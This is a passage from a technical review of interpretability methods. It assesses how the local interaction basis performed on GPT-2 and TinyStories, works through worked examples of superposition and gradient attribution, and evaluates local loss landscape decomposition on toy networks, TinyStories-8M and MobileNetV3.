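| Tokens used for Jacobians | 512,000 | 10 million |
| Tokens per activation | about 670 | about 156,000 |

### Token position and little else

The first four LIB directions in GPT-2 were easy to interpret, because token position explained about 97 per cent of their variance. The first direction separates the first token of a text from the others, and the second grows steadily along the text. The third and fourth rise and fall like sine waves, which accounts for the helix that Adam Yedidia described in GPT-2's position embeddings in 2023. But PCA found very similar directions, so the Jacobians added nothing here.

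To interpret the other features, Bushnaq and colleagues looked at the tokens where each feature was highest and lowest, and at samples from four ranges in between. Feature 105, at the start of the sixth block, was highest on the first token of surnames and brand names, such as "Nugent" and "Tupperware". Two examples from one of the intermediate ranges fitted this pattern, but others did not.

Feature 109 was harder to interpret. Most of its highest values fell on the word "Hawk" in the name of one graphics card, and others on surnames beginning with H. Its lowest values fell mostly on "cos" and similar tokens. These patterns did not explain the intermediate values, so Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that the interpretation was probably wrong, though someone who had seen only the top examples might have accepted it.

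They picked three more features at random, and two had no clear theme. The third was strongly negative on words about watching, but its positive and intermediate values did not fit that theme. PCA features were about as hard to interpret, so the rotation that distinguishes LIB from PCA had not helped. Bushnaq and colleagues add in a footnote that, in their subjective judgement, sparse autoencoder features were easier to interpret than LIB features.

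### The interaction graph

In each block of GPT-2's LIB graph, the four sets of edges for layer normalisation were mostly one-to-one, apart from those to and from the variance. The edge from the first positional feature to the variance was the strongest, which makes sense because GPT-2's activations are unusually large at the first token.

The other two sets, across attention and across the MLP, describe most of the block's computation, and they were dense. In the attention layer, the first two positional features had strong edges to most of the output features. Bushnaq and colleagues expected this, since attention often depends on position. They could not interpret much else in the graph, and they found no evidence of modules.

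They then removed the weakest edges until the model's loss had risen by 0.1, which means that the probability the model gives to the correct token falls by about a tenth on average (as a geometric mean). They call this increase relatively large and chose it only to compare the two bases. In both bases, they could remove 80 to 95 per cent of the interactions.

Two layers of 768 features each have about 590,000 possible edges between them, so keeping 5 to 20 per cent still leaves roughly 29,000 to 118,000, or between 38 and 154 incoming edges for the average feature. The CIFAR-10 networks, by contrast, needed fewer than 1 per cent of the edges between their hidden layers to keep almost all their accuracy.

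LIB was somewhat sparser than PCA in most of GPT-2's MLP layers and some of its early attention layers, but the results were noisy. Apollo Research summarised the GPT-2 results as showing no increase in sparsity. On TinyStories-1M, LIB was sparser than PCA in every attention and MLP layer, though the interactions remained relatively dense. The layer normalisation results were mixed and differed a lot between the two models.

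Bushnaq and colleagues did not rerun the GPT-2 experiment with more data. They reasoned that a gain like the one on TinyStories-1M might raise the share of removable edges from about 80 to 90 per cent, but would still not make GPT-2 understandable.

### Three features in two dimensions

Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that LIB failed on language models because these models have more features per layer than dimensions, contrary to LIB's assumption. A commenter on Apollo Research's summary made the same guess, arguing that no ordinary set of axes will give a good decomposition if features are in superposition.

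A small example shows what LIB does in that case. Suppose a layer with two activations represents three features, along directions 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), d₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2).

Each input contains exactly one feature, and the three are equally frequent, so the activation h is d₁, d₂ or d₃ with equal probability. The mean is zero, and the covariance matrix is

G = (d₁d₁ᵀ + d₂d₂ᵀ + d₃d₃ᵀ)/3 = ½ I,

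where I is the identity matrix. The variance is ½ in every direction, so PCA cannot prefer one direction to another. Whitening multiplies all activations by √2.

The next layer is the last, and it has one unit for each feature:

gᵢ = ReLU(dᵢ · h).

If feature 1 is present, the first unit receives 1 and the other two receive −½, which ReLU changes to zero. The network therefore separates the three features perfectly, even though they share two dimensions.

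On an input with feature i, only unit i has a non-zero derivative, and with respect to the whitened activations it is dᵢ/√2. LIB rotates the last layer into its PCA basis, but this does not change the sum of squares in M. So

M = (d₁d₁ᵀ + d₂d₂ᵀ + d₃d₃ᵀ)/6 = ¼ I.

Any two perpendicular directions are eigenvectors of this matrix, so rounding errors or sampling noise will determine which pair LIB returns. More data would not help, because it would only bring G and M closer to exact multiples of the identity.

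Suppose LIB returns the original axes, h₁ and h₂. The first unit depends only on h₁, but the other two depend on both axes, which makes five connections. Most other pairs of directions give six. Using the three features as coordinates would give three connections, and only one coordinate would be non-zero on any input.

The example combines a problem caused by superposition with a tie, which can occur without superposition. Two independent features at right angles, with the same variance and the same effect on the next layer, also make G and M multiples of the identity, so LIB can return any rotation of them even though there are no more features than dimensions.

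Unequal frequencies remove the tie. If feature 1 appears on half of the inputs and the other two on a quarter each, M has eigenvalues 0.35 and 0.14, and LIB returns h₁ and h₂. h₁ separates feature 1 from the other two, but h₂ is positive for feature 2 and negative for feature 3, so it still mixes them. Two directions are too few to give each of the three features its own.

Some of the GPT-2 features look like such mixtures. Feature 109 had "Hawk" at one end and "cos" at the other, with no apparent connection between them. Superposition would produce features like this, but so would a badly chosen rotation of features that were not in superposition.

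Bushnaq and colleagues suggest in a footnote that a layer might use some of its dimensions for features that are always present and pack a larger number of sparse features into the rest. The positional features fit this picture. Every token has a position, so position could have its own few directions. PCA and LIB would both find those directions but miss the sparse features.

The comparison with sparse autoencoders also favours superposition, but SAEs both have more directions than LIB and select only a few of them for each input. One could separate these effects by training a sparse dictionary with only 768 directions on GPT-2. If its features were as readable as those of a larger dictionary, LIB's assumption about the number of features might be right and its way of choosing directions wrong. Bushnaq and colleagues do not report such a test.

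### Too few Jacobians

A shortage of data is a simpler possible explanation. When two eigenvalues of M are nearly equal, small sampling errors can turn their eigenvectors by a large angle. Suppose the true M is a 2×2 matrix with 1 and 0.98 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If a limited sample gives 0.01 instead of each zero, the eigenvectors turn by 22.5 degrees. With 768 directions, many eigenvalues are likely to be close together, and the GPT-2 Jacobians came from only 500 texts.

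LIB's clearer advantage on TinyStories-1M would be expected if data were the problem, but that model is also much smaller, and Bushnaq and colleagues say that either difference could be responsible. They don't report recomputing the TinyStories basis from 500 stories to see whether the advantage over PCA disappeared, which could have separated the two explanations. They also don't report computing the GPT-2 basis twice, from separate halves of the data, to see whether the same directions came out.

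More data would probably not have made the method work, though. TinyStories-1M had over 200 times as many Jacobian tokens per activation as GPT-2, and LIB's features there were still no more interpretable than PCA's. A shortage of Jacobians may explain why LIB barely beat PCA on GPT-2, but not why it failed on both models.

### One graph for all inputs

Alternatively, the interactions may be sparse on each input and look dense only because LIB combines them across inputs. The ablation test removes the same edges on every input, so a network that uses a few interactions on each text, but different ones for different texts, would need many edges in total even in a perfect basis.

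If each kind of text needed a random 1 per cent of the edges, a hundred kinds would together need about 63 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Each toy network did one narrow task, while GPT-2 predicts web text on many subjects, so this explanation fits LIB's results about as well as superposition does.

The edge counts don't show whether the problem is the averaging or the basis. To find out, one could run a different ablation, ranking the edges separately for each input and counting how many that input needs. If a few hundred were enough, the problem would be the averaging, but if each input still needed tens of thousands, it would more likely be the basis.

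Averaging the edges cannot explain why the features were hard to interpret, because LIB determines the features before it calculates any edges. However, M is also an average over the dataset, so LIB uses a single set of directions for all text, and directions that suit one kind of text may be wrong for another.

### Sparse circuits of neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) looked for sparse computation one task at a time. Arora, Wu and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model than GPT-2 small, on sentences in which the verb must agree with its subject, such as "The parents are". For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of sentences to estimate each neuron's effect on the choice between the singular and plural verb, and ranked the neurons by that effect. They then set every neuron outside the top group to its average activation and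 checked the result on 40 new pairs.

About 200 MLP neurons were enough to preserve almost all of the model's preference for the right verb, and removing them almost eliminated it. These neuron circuits were about as small as circuits made of SAE features, so on this task an overcomplete dictionary had no advantage in sparsity. Arora and colleagues found a similar pattern in two Gemma 2 models.

The result depends on the choice of MLP activations. Arora and colleagues used the activations just after the nonlinearity. When they instead used the MLP's output, which is a linear function of those activations, the circuits had to be about 100 times as large. They suggest that this is because the hidden layer has a privileged basis and the output does not.

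The LIB graphs of GPT-2 skipped this hidden layer, going straight from the activations entering the MLP to the residual stream after it. Including the hidden layer would not have helped, because the step from it to the residual stream is linear. For a linear step, LIB reuses the features of the next layer, so it would have replaced the neurons with coordinates of the residual stream.

This is evidence against LIB's basis being the sparsest available, which Bushnaq and colleagues had never proven. The global version gave similar results on TinyStories-1M, so LIB probably didn't fail because it measured effects on the next layer instead of the final one. But both versions use directions that are perpendicular after whitening, and neither can search for bases without that property.

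The neuron result is less clearly evidence against superposition. The hidden layer of a transformer's MLP is usually several times as wide as the residual stream. Each neuron writes to the stream along its own direction, so these directions are overcomplete in the stream even though the neurons are an ordinary basis for the hidden layer. Neurons may work well partly because there are so many of them.

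The sizes of the circuits also support the averaging explanation, since 200 neurons is a tiny fraction of the model. But Bushnaq and colleagues counted edges, and a circuit with few neurons can have a great many edges. When Arora and colleagues tested the edges among their top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 to recover over 80 per cent of the model's preference. That is within the range that GPT-2 needed between two layers in the LIB graph, though the two figures are not directly comparable, because Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately at each token position and allow edges between distant layers.

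Small circuits can also misrepresent how a model works. The post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, which concerns models trained to have few non-zero weights, gives evidence that this can happen even when a pruning method finds small circuits that perform the task well. It therefore warns against judging explanations only by circuit size and task performance. Arora and colleagues partly guard against this problem by also removing the circuit and by changing its neurons directly. On questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", changing a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital in most examples.

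### Ranking the edges

Some of the density in LIB's graphs may come from how the edges were ranked rather than from the basis, because the ablation test removes important edges too early if their scores are too low. Bushnaq and colleagues used a single derivative for each input instead of computing the integral in integrated gradients.

Arora and colleagues found integrated gradients less reliable than RelP. For each input, RelP treats the attention weights, the normalisation factors and part of the MLP's nonlinearity as constants, so that most of the network becomes linear. Where two quantities are multiplied, it halves the derivatives. In the earlier example of a feature with value 3 multiplied by one with value 2, each feature therefore gets a share of 3 instead of 6. The full integral also gives 3. RelP found smaller circuits in almost every setting and ranked edges better, using one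 backward pass instead of ten.

A saturated softmax could also hide an important edge. A commenter on Apollo Research's summary doubted that this explained LIB's failure, arguing that two features always connected through a saturated softmax can exchange at most one bit of information, though that bit may matter a great deal. The commenter got similar results with gradients along a whole path, which suggests that the missing integral was not decisive. A poor ranking would affect PCA as well as LIB, so it might explain why both graphs were dense, but not why LIB's features were hard to read.

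### Readable directions from Jacobians

LIB's failure might suggest that Jacobians are a poor guide to the features of a language model. Later work at Anthropic makes that unlikely. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, derive readable directions from Jacobians in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and related models. For each layer ℓ they compute

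J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final layer, t′)/∂h(layer ℓ, t),

where h is the residual stream and the average runs over 1,000 prompts, all positions t and all positions t′ from t onwards. They multiply J_ℓ by the unembedding matrix W_U, which turns the final state of the stream into a score for every token. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is then a direction in layer ℓ that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce one particular token, now or later.

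When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of a sport, the direction for "Soccer" was strongly active before the model answered "Soccer". Swapping it for the "Rugby" direction changed the answer to "Rugby". They also split the model's representations of concepts into two parts, one made of up to 16 of these directions and one containing the rest. The first part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, but swapping it for another concept's put that concept among the model's top five answers on 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the other part at the same strength. This supports one of the ideas behind LIB, that variance is a poor measure of influence.

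The main mathematical difference is that LIB averages products of derivatives, while Gurnee and colleagues average the derivatives themselves. If a direction raises an output on half of the inputs and lowers it equally on the other half, the average derivative is zero but the average square is not. Averaging the derivatives therefore cancels effects that depend on context, and Gurnee and colleagues consider this step essential. In LIB, such effects add up. So averaging over many texts does not by itself make directions unreadable.

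In the example with three features in two dimensions, the average Jacobian from h to the three units has the rows d₁/3, d₂/3 and d₃/3, which point along the three feature directions. LIB uses the same derivatives but combines them into ¼ I. The Jacobians contained the information about superposition, and LIB lost it by squaring, averaging and looking for perpendicular directions. The average Jacobian recovers the feature directions here only because each feature has its own output unit.

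The vocabulary of a language model already provides outputs of this kind, which also explains why the directions are easy to label. The set of directions is overcomplete because the vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so its overcompleteness does not prove that the model has more features than dimensions. Typically only about 25 directions are active at once, which is more informative because one would expect it from a sparse code.

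The method's directions never account for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the activations, and they are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. They show which concepts are present in a layer, but not which weights put them there. Gurnee and colleagues say they have not found how a concept enters this set of active directions.

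## Local loss landscape decomposition and its tests on toy models

Local loss landscape decomposition (L3D) looks for a network's parts in its weights instead of in the activations of one layer. Chrisman and colleagues reason that if a group of weights plays no part in processing an input, changing those weights will not change the output for that input. They look for directions in parameter space, which they call subnetworks, and each should affect the output on only a few inputs.

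In symbols, let f(x, W) be the output for input x when the weights are W, and let W₀ be the trained weights. A direction v is unused on x if

f(x, W₀ + δv) ≈ f(x, W₀)

for a step of size δ. For small steps, this holds when v is at right angles to the gradient of every output on x. LIB's theory required this for all the training inputs at once, but L3D considers each input separately.

### Why each gradient needs a reference output

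To find which directions matter on an input, L3D takes the gradient of a single number that depends on the weights. This number can't be the distance between the changed output and the original output, because at W₀ that distance is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient is zero too. The training loss has a similar problem, because its gradient can be zero on an input that the network already gets exactly right, even though the network must have used some of its weights to get the answer.

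Chrisman and colleagues instead compare the output with the network's output on another, randomly chosen input. The result is the divergence gradient,

g = ∇D(f(x, W), r), evaluated at W = W₀,

where r is the reference output and D measures the distance between the two outputs. D is usually the squared error for ordinary numbers and the KL divergence for probabilities. Taking a small step against g is the quickest way to bring the output for x closer to r.

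For the squared error, the chain rule gives

g = 2 Σᵢ (fᵢ − rᵢ) ∇fᵢ.

Each output contributes to g in proportion to its distance from the reference. If a network outputs (1, 0), only the first output contributes when the reference is (0, 0), and only the second contributes when it is (1, 1). Random references therefore vary which outputs contribute. The less compute-intensive variant of NPEFF lacked this variation.

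Chrisman and colleagues also hope that drawing references at random will average out errors that arise because a gradient describes the loss landscape only at one point and can mislead if the landscape bends sharply nearby. They would not expect a single fixed reference, such as the mean output, to do this. For research on a particular behaviour, they suggest choosing the pairs by hand so that the two samples differ only in that behaviour.

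L3D's references are the network's own outputs, so it looks for directions that can move one normal output towards another. Chrisman and colleagues ask whether this definition is too narrow. A network might have a "scaffolding" that is relevant to every output and supports more specific parts, and it is unclear whether a decomposition should include it.

### Rebuilding gradients from a few directions

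L3D learns two matrices, V_in and V_out. The rows of V_out are the subnetworks, and V_in determines how much of each subnetwork a gradient contains. Training repeats the following steps on small batches of samples:

1. Compute a divergence gradient g for each sample, written as a row with one entry for each weight.
2. Multiply it by V_in to get one coefficient for each subnetwork.
3. Keep the largest coefficients in the batch, ignoring their signs, and set the others to zero.
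4. Multiply the remaining coefficients by V_out to rebuild the gradient.
5. Adjust both matrices to make the rebuilt gradients more accurate.

The rebuilt gradient is

ĝ = TopK(gV_in)V_out,

and training minimises the squared error ‖g − ĝ‖² relative to ‖g‖². An error of 20 per cent means that the subnetworks account for 80 per cent of the gradients' squared length. The procedure resembles a sparse autoencoder for gradients, with a fixed limit on the number of active entries in place of a penalty.

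In all their toy experiments, Chrisman and colleagues kept 10 per cent of the coefficients and used batches of 32 samples. With five subnetworks, a batch has 160 coefficients and L3D keeps 16 of them. One sample can use two subnetworks while another uses none. A scaffolding that contributed to every sample would need 32 coefficients, twice as many as L3D keeps, so it would be hard to represent with these settings.

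L3D needs separate matrices for reading a gradient's coefficients and rebuilding the gradient from them, because subnetworks may overlap. Suppose a network with two weights has subnetworks v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8). The gradient (2, 0) is exactly 2v₁, but its dot product with v₂ is 1.2, so using dot products with the subnetworks as coefficients would wrongly include v₂. If the columns of V_in are (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), the gradient's dot products with them give the correct coefficients, 2 and 0.

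But moving the weights along v₂ still changes the sample's divergence at a rate of 1.2, even though its coefficient for v₂ is zero. The rate is zero only for directions at right angles to the gradient, such as (0, 1.25). So when subnetworks overlap, L3D can reconstruct each gradient from a few of them and still violate its starting premise. Matena and Raffel had to correct for the same kind of overlap in NPEFF.

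### Low-rank subnetworks and impact scores

To save memory, Chrisman and colleagues store both matrices in a compressed form called the Tucker decomposition, which writes a large array of numbers as a small core multiplied by a thin matrix for each axis. For a subnetwork's share of one weight matrix, this gives

v = AGBᵀ,

where G is the core. If the weight matrix is 100 × 100, the full v has 10,000 entries. At rank 1, A and B have 100 entries each and G has one, for a total of 201. The same method works for the weights of convolutional networks, which have four axes.

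A rank-1 piece reads one direction in a layer and writes one direction in the next, like a single component of an SVD. A subnetwork has a piece for every weight matrix in the part of the network under study, so it can cover several layers. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) contrasts L3D, whose subnetworks may have higher rank, with stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), which splits each matrix into rank-1 pieces.

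After training, Chrisman and colleagues give each subnetwork an impact score for each sample. The score measures how strongly the subnetwork affects the divergence between the sample's output and a reference, averaged over several references. Averaging helps because a single reference may happen to match the sample on the output the subnetwork controls, which would hide the subnetwork's effect. The samples with the highest scores indicate what the subnetwork might do.

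### Sensitive weights and the weights a network uses

A divergence gradient describes what would happen if the weights changed. It can be large for a weight that the network does not use at all. Take the network

f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with weights (0, 3),

which ignores x₁ and triples x₂. On the input (1, 0) it outputs 0. Suppose the reference is 3, its output on the input (0, 1). The squared error is 9, and the gradient is

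g = 2(0 − 3)(1, 0) = (−6, 0).

To rebuild this gradient, L3D needs a subnetwork that points along w₁, which is zero in this network. The gradient is correct, since raising w₁ would bring the output closer to 3. But the subnetwork describes something the network could learn to do with x₁, an input it does not currently use. A method whose parts had to add up to the weights (0, 3) would not need to include w₁.

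In a linear network with a single layer and a single output, the gradient is 2(f − r)x, which is a multiple of the input x. The weights affect only its sign and length. Applying L3D to such a network would essentially give a sparse dictionary for the data. Gradients in deeper networks depend more on the weights, because the derivative with respect to a weight in one layer involves the weights in later layers, and the weights determine which ReLUs are on.

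*Is Saliency Really Captured By Gradient?* (Yasin, Hare and Marcu, 2024) draws the same distinction for input features. Gradients measure sensitivity by definition, but in the paper's experiments gradients did not necessarily identify the features that were important for a model's prediction.

Gradients can also be wrong about the relative size of the weights that a network does use. Suppose a weight e carries the input to a hidden unit, and a weight d carries it on to the output:

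f = d·e·x, with (e, d) = (2, 1).

The derivative with respect to e is dx, and the derivative with respect to d is ex. The weights are (2, 1), so the gradient of the output is (1, 2)x, and the larger weight has the smaller derivative. In a longer chain of weights, the derivative for each weight is the product of all the others, so it is inversely proportional to that weight.

The network computes 2x for any pair of weights whose product is 2. With weights (20, 0.1), the gradient is (0.1, 20)x, almost at right angles to the weights. So L3D could return very different subnetworks for two networks that compute the same function. LIB's theory was meant to rule out this kind of dependence.

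*Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) gives the general rule for a product of two matrices. Multiplying the first matrix by c and dividing the second by c divides the first's gradient by c and multiplies the second's by c. Kim used this kind of rescaling to rewrite a film-review classifier without changing its predictions, then pruned attention heads from the original and rewritten versions according to the size of their gradients. Each version lost 22 heads, four of which differed between the two. One pruned model classified 94.84 per cent of the reviews correctly, and the other 50.92 per cent, which is about as many as guessing would.

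The effect was probably smaller in L3D's toy models, because Chrisman and colleagues trained them with the AdamW optimiser, which usually includes weight decay. When two weights have a product of 2, weight decay favours making both √2, and the gradient then points along the weights.

Multiplying each derivative by its weight would remove both problems in these examples. The unused weight w₁ would get a score of zero, and e and d would both get 2x, whichever pair of weights the network has. Kim notes that such products cancel this kind of rescaling. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) uses gradients in this way to score components that sum to the weights.

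Even these products can be poor estimates of the effect of removing a part. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) say that gradient-based attributions often approximate true causal importance badly and sometimes fail basic sanity checks. They were explaining why they had moved on from APD's attributions, but L3D also relies on gradients. Two of the three had co-written the L3D paper less than three months earlier.

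### Four toy models

Chrisman and colleagues tested L3D on four small networks in which they had good reason to expect particular subnetworks. The inputs had a stated sparsity of 0.05, which presumably means each feature was present in about 5 per cent of samples. They trained L3D on only 1,000 samples from each network, included the biases, and used nearly the same settings for all four.

| Network | Inputs | Subnetworks | Kept per sample, on average | Reconstruction error |
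|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition | 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 19% |
| Circuit superposition | 10 | 10 | 1 | 6.4% |
| Correlated groups | 30 | 8 | 0.8 | Similar at ranks 1 and 5 |
| Squaring | 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 32% |

The errors are hard to compare between networks because L3D always kept 10 per cent of the coefficients, which let a network with more subnetworks use more of them on each sample. This alone may explain why the error was lower for circuit superposition than for the simpler network in the first row.

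### Superposition

The simplest network is the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, which passes five sparse features through two hidden dimensions and is trained to reconstruct them at the output. The features share the two dimensions, but each weight serves only one feature. Braun and colleagues argue that the network's mechanisms are the five columns of its weight matrix. If an input contains only one feature, setting the other four columns to zero barely changes the output.

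L3D found a subnetwork for each of the five features. PCA, SVD and LIB cannot do this, but L3D can because its directions lie in parameter space, which has many more dimensions than the hidden layer.

Even the right subnetworks would not rebuild these gradients perfectly, so the error of 19 per cent is less surprising than it may seem for such a small network. Suppose a feature has the value x, and its incoming and outgoing weight vectors both have length 1. When its output is on, the gradient of that output has a part of length x for each weight vector and a part of length 1 for the bias. At x = 1 the three parts are equally long, but at x = 0.2 the bias part is five times as long as each of the others. A single fixed direction cannot match both gradients, and one that fits perfectly at x = 1 misses about 40 per cent of the squared length at x = 0.2.

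Interference between the features may also have contributed. When Braun and colleagues tested APD on the same network, they found training much less reliable than on a version with 40 features and 10 dimensions. They suspected that representing five features in two dimensions created too much noise.

### Circuit superposition

Chrisman and colleagues thought it very unlikely that circuits in real networks use entirely separate weights, because this would limit how many circuits a network could hold. They therefore designed a toy network whose circuits have to share weights. They define circuit superposition as subnetworks having weights in common or, more generally, pointing in non-orthogonal directions.

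The network has the same design as before, but it learns to output weighted sums of its inputs, y = Ax, where the entries of A are random numbers between 0 and 3. With two inputs, for example, it might have to compute y₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ + 3x₂. The weights leading to y₁ then serve both x₁ and x₂. The actual network had ten inputs, ten outputs and five hidden units. (The paper says five hidden layers, apparently a slip.)

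L3D decomposed the model into ten rank-1 subnetworks, each of which corresponded strongly to one input. To check the subnetworks, Chrisman and colleagues tried to recover the coefficients in A from them. For each subnetwork, they multiplied the entries along the path from its input through the hidden layer to each output. Because subnetworks have a fixed length, this method can recover the coefficients only up to a common factor. The r² between the results and the true coefficients was 0.92.

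This is good evidence that L3D separated the inputs, even though they shared weights. It is weaker evidence that the subnetworks show how the weights do the computation, because the coefficients also enter the divergence gradient through the outputs. Suppose one input, x = 1, reaches a hidden unit through a weight of 1, and weights of 3 and 1 connect that unit to two outputs. With the reference (0, 0), the gradient for the two outgoing weights is (6, 2). Its 3 to 1 ratio comes from the outputs, which are (3, 1).

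References close to zero would have been common in the experiment, because if each of ten features is absent 95 per cent of the time, about 60 per cent of samples contain no features. Someone who already knew to treat the inputs separately could also recover A by presenting one input at a time and reading the outputs. L3D's contribution was to find this separation without being told what the features were.

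### Correlated groups

In these two networks, each subnetwork handles a single input, so rank 1 should be enough. To test a case that should need a higher rank, Chrisman and colleagues trained a network of the same kind on 30 inputs in six groups of five, where the inputs in a group were always present or absent together. They expected one subnetwork of rank 5 for each group.

They gave L3D eight subnetworks, two more than it should need. In the rank-3 version, six of them each corresponded to one group and two were "dead", meaning no sample used them in the last round of training. (They mention five groups in the text, but the design has six, matching the number of live subnetworks.) Without the two spare subnetworks, training often got stuck on a poor solution. Chrisman and colleagues compare this to sparse autoencoders, where spare directions help training even if they end up unused.

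Surprisingly, subnetworks of rank 1 rebuilt the gradients nearly as well as those of rank 5. A likely reason is that for a single sample, the gradient of a weight matrix in this network has rank 1, because each entry is the product of one activation and one derivative. Raising a subnetwork's rank also adds only limited flexibility, because the whole subnetwork is multiplied by a single coefficient on each sample and so cannot match five features whose values vary separately. The experiment therefore supports L3D's ability to find the groups, but not their rank.

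The groups also depend on the data as much as on the weights. L3D had only eight subnetworks for 30 inputs, so it could not use a separate one for each, and the most efficient grouping combined inputs that always occur together. The best eight subnetworks would probably be different if the same network were run on data in which the features occurred separately.

### Squaring

The networks so far are close to linear apart from their ReLUs, so a gradient at one point gives a lot of information about the landscape further away. The remaining network was meant to be harder. It has five inputs between −1 and 1, four hidden layers of ten GELU neurons, and five outputs that should each equal the square of the matching input. Chrisman and colleagues expected five subnetworks but did not know what rank they should have.

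With five subnetworks of rank 2, L3D found one for each input and its square, but the error was 32 per cent, the highest reported. Chrisman and colleagues attribute much of this error to the limit on coefficients. Keeping 10 per cent of five subnetworks allows only half a subnetwork per sample on average, and they suggest the limit for this network should have been at least 20 per cent.

The limit of 0.5 was tight. If each feature is present 5 per cent of the time, an average of about 0.49 of the five outputs should differ noticeably from a random reference on each sample, because the feature is present in the sample or the reference. That is almost the whole limit, even if each such output needs only one subnetwork. An output may well need more than one, because a network of this kind can use some neurons for positive inputs and others for negative ones, and the gradients for 0.8 and −0.8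 would then point in different directions.

Chrisman and colleagues also decomposed the network into 3, 5, 10 and 15 subnetworks of rank 1. With three, L3D still found subnetworks for single inputs, but covered only three of the five inputs. Using more subnetworks reduced the error and left a few more of them dead. Encouragingly, each live subnetwork remained specific to one input.

The error could have fallen because L3D had more subnetworks to choose from or because it used more of them at once. It kept 10 per cent of the coefficients each time, so the average number it could use on a sample rose from 0.3 with three subnetworks to 1.5 with fifteen. Holding that number constant would separate the two effects.

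### Moving the weights along a subnetwork

If a subnetwork is a real part of the computation, moving the weights along it should change only the outputs that depend on it. Chrisman and colleagues tested this on the superposition and squaring networks.

In the superposition network, moving the weights far enough along a single subnetwork could switch off the computation for its feature. For each subnetwork, the output that changed most on average was the one for the matching feature. This is a stricter test than reconstructing the gradients, because it requires changing the weights and running the network again.

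Switching a computation off is not the same as removing its weights, as the network f = d·e·x illustrates. Starting from (e, d) = (2, 1), a step of t along the gradient direction (1, 2) gives

f = (2 + t)(1 + 2t)x.

At t = −0.5 the weights are (1.5, 0) and the output is zero for every input, so the computation is off, although most of e remains. At t = −1 the weights are (1, −1), and the network computes −x. Switching the computation off therefore requires stopping at the right point, but the subnetwork gives only a direction, not how far to move. In the superposition network, moving too far matters less, because the output ReLU turns negative values into zero.

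For the squaring network, Chrisman and colleagues moved the weights by various amounts along each subnetwork and measured the outputs for 1,000 inputs. Over moderate distances, only the outputs that involved the subnetwork changed appreciably. Larger steps did begin to affect other samples, but the relevant samples still changed far more. (They say they drew these inputs from the distribution for the superposition network. If so, all the inputs were zero or positive, and the test did not cover the squares of negative numbers.)

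They also changed the squaring network's weights along two subnetworks at once. For the most part, each output responded to its own subnetwork and hardly at all to the other. This test matters because two changes that are harmless separately can interfere when combined, as in the loss w₁²w₂² from the theory behind LIB, and gradients at a single point cannot rule that out.

The paper does not report interventions on the circuit-superposition network, which would be the most demanding case because its subnetworks overlap by design. Moving the weights along one subnetwork is therefore more likely to disturb samples that depend on another. The interventions on the two tested networks also provide little evidence about how far one can safely move the weights of a large model.

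Chrisman and colleagues were somewhat surprised that local gradients worked so well. They suspect this depends on large networks having more weights than they need, which would give them broad basins in the loss landscape and leave room for subnetworks that barely interfere with one another. They warn that if a future training method packed computations more tightly, moving along one subnetwork might disturb many others, and L3D could stop working.

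## Local loss landscape decomposition on a language model and an image model

Chrisman and colleagues also tried L3D on two existing models, TinyStories-8M (a larger relative of the TinyStories-1M model used for LIB) and the image classifier MobileNetV3-small. Nobody knows which mechanisms these models contain, so the subnetworks could not be checked against a known answer. The researchers describe the results as mainly qualitative. They used little computing power or tuning, and they call their choices of block, rank and number of subnetworks relatively arbitrary.

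### One block from each model

They decomposed only one block of each model to save memory and time. In the language model they chose an attention block, because sparse dictionary methods have struggled with attention.

| | TinyStories-8M | MobileNetV3-small |
|---|---|---|
| Type of block | Attention | Convolutional |
| Block number in the main text | 7 | 4 |
| Block number in the appendix | 4 | 7 |
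| Training samples | 10,000 texts of 16 tokens | 10,000 images from CIFAR-100 |
| Subnetworks | 100 | 100 |
| Dead subnetworks | None | 40% |
| Reconstruction error | 40% | 23% |

The main text and the appendix give different block numbers for both models, and it looks as if someone swapped them. The appendix is more likely to be right, because it lists the weight matrices by their names in the code.

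L3D again kept 10 per cent of the coefficients, so it used an average of ten subnetworks per sample. Chrisman and colleagues suggest that the language model's high error may come from using only 100 subnetworks. For the image model, they suggest adding a loss term that sparse autoencoder researchers use to discourage dead directions. The image model had the lower error, but they found its subnetworks harder to interpret.

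L3D can in principle find a mechanism that spans several layers, but the trial could not test this because it decomposed only one block. The texts were 16 tokens long, so the trial also could not reveal attention over longer distances.

### Clear and unclear subnetworks

To interpret the language model's subnetworks, Chrisman and colleagues computed impact scores on 10,000 new texts, averaging over ten reference outputs. For each subnetwork they list the five texts with the highest impact scores, each cut off at the token where the subnetwork had the most effect. Beside each text they list the five possible next tokens whose scores would change fastest if the weights moved along the subnetwork.

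The main text shows ten subnetworks that they call "cherry-picked", and the appendix shows all 100. This table has three of the ten and four that appear only in the appendix:

| Subnetwork | Source | Share of samples using it | Endings of the top texts | Most affected next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | Selected | 2.3% | "Thank" (all five) | "you" (all five) |
| 21 | Selected | 9.4% | "the" (all five) | "hospital", "couch", "swings", "phone", "ball" |
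| 76 | Selected | 41.1% | "books", "park" (three), "wanted" | "in", a comma (two), "with", "to" |
| 51 | Appendix | 5.1% | "Tim" (all five) | "my" (all five) |
| 39 | Appendix | 7.9% | "didn't" (four), "does not" | "know" (four), "like" |
| 53 | Appendix | 10.1% | An opening quotation mark (two), "have", "a l", "that" | "Hello", "Give", "fun", "ily", "night" |
| 85 | Appendix | 7.3% | "cray", "as he", "what to", "of the", "made" | "ons", "could", "say", "day", "a" |

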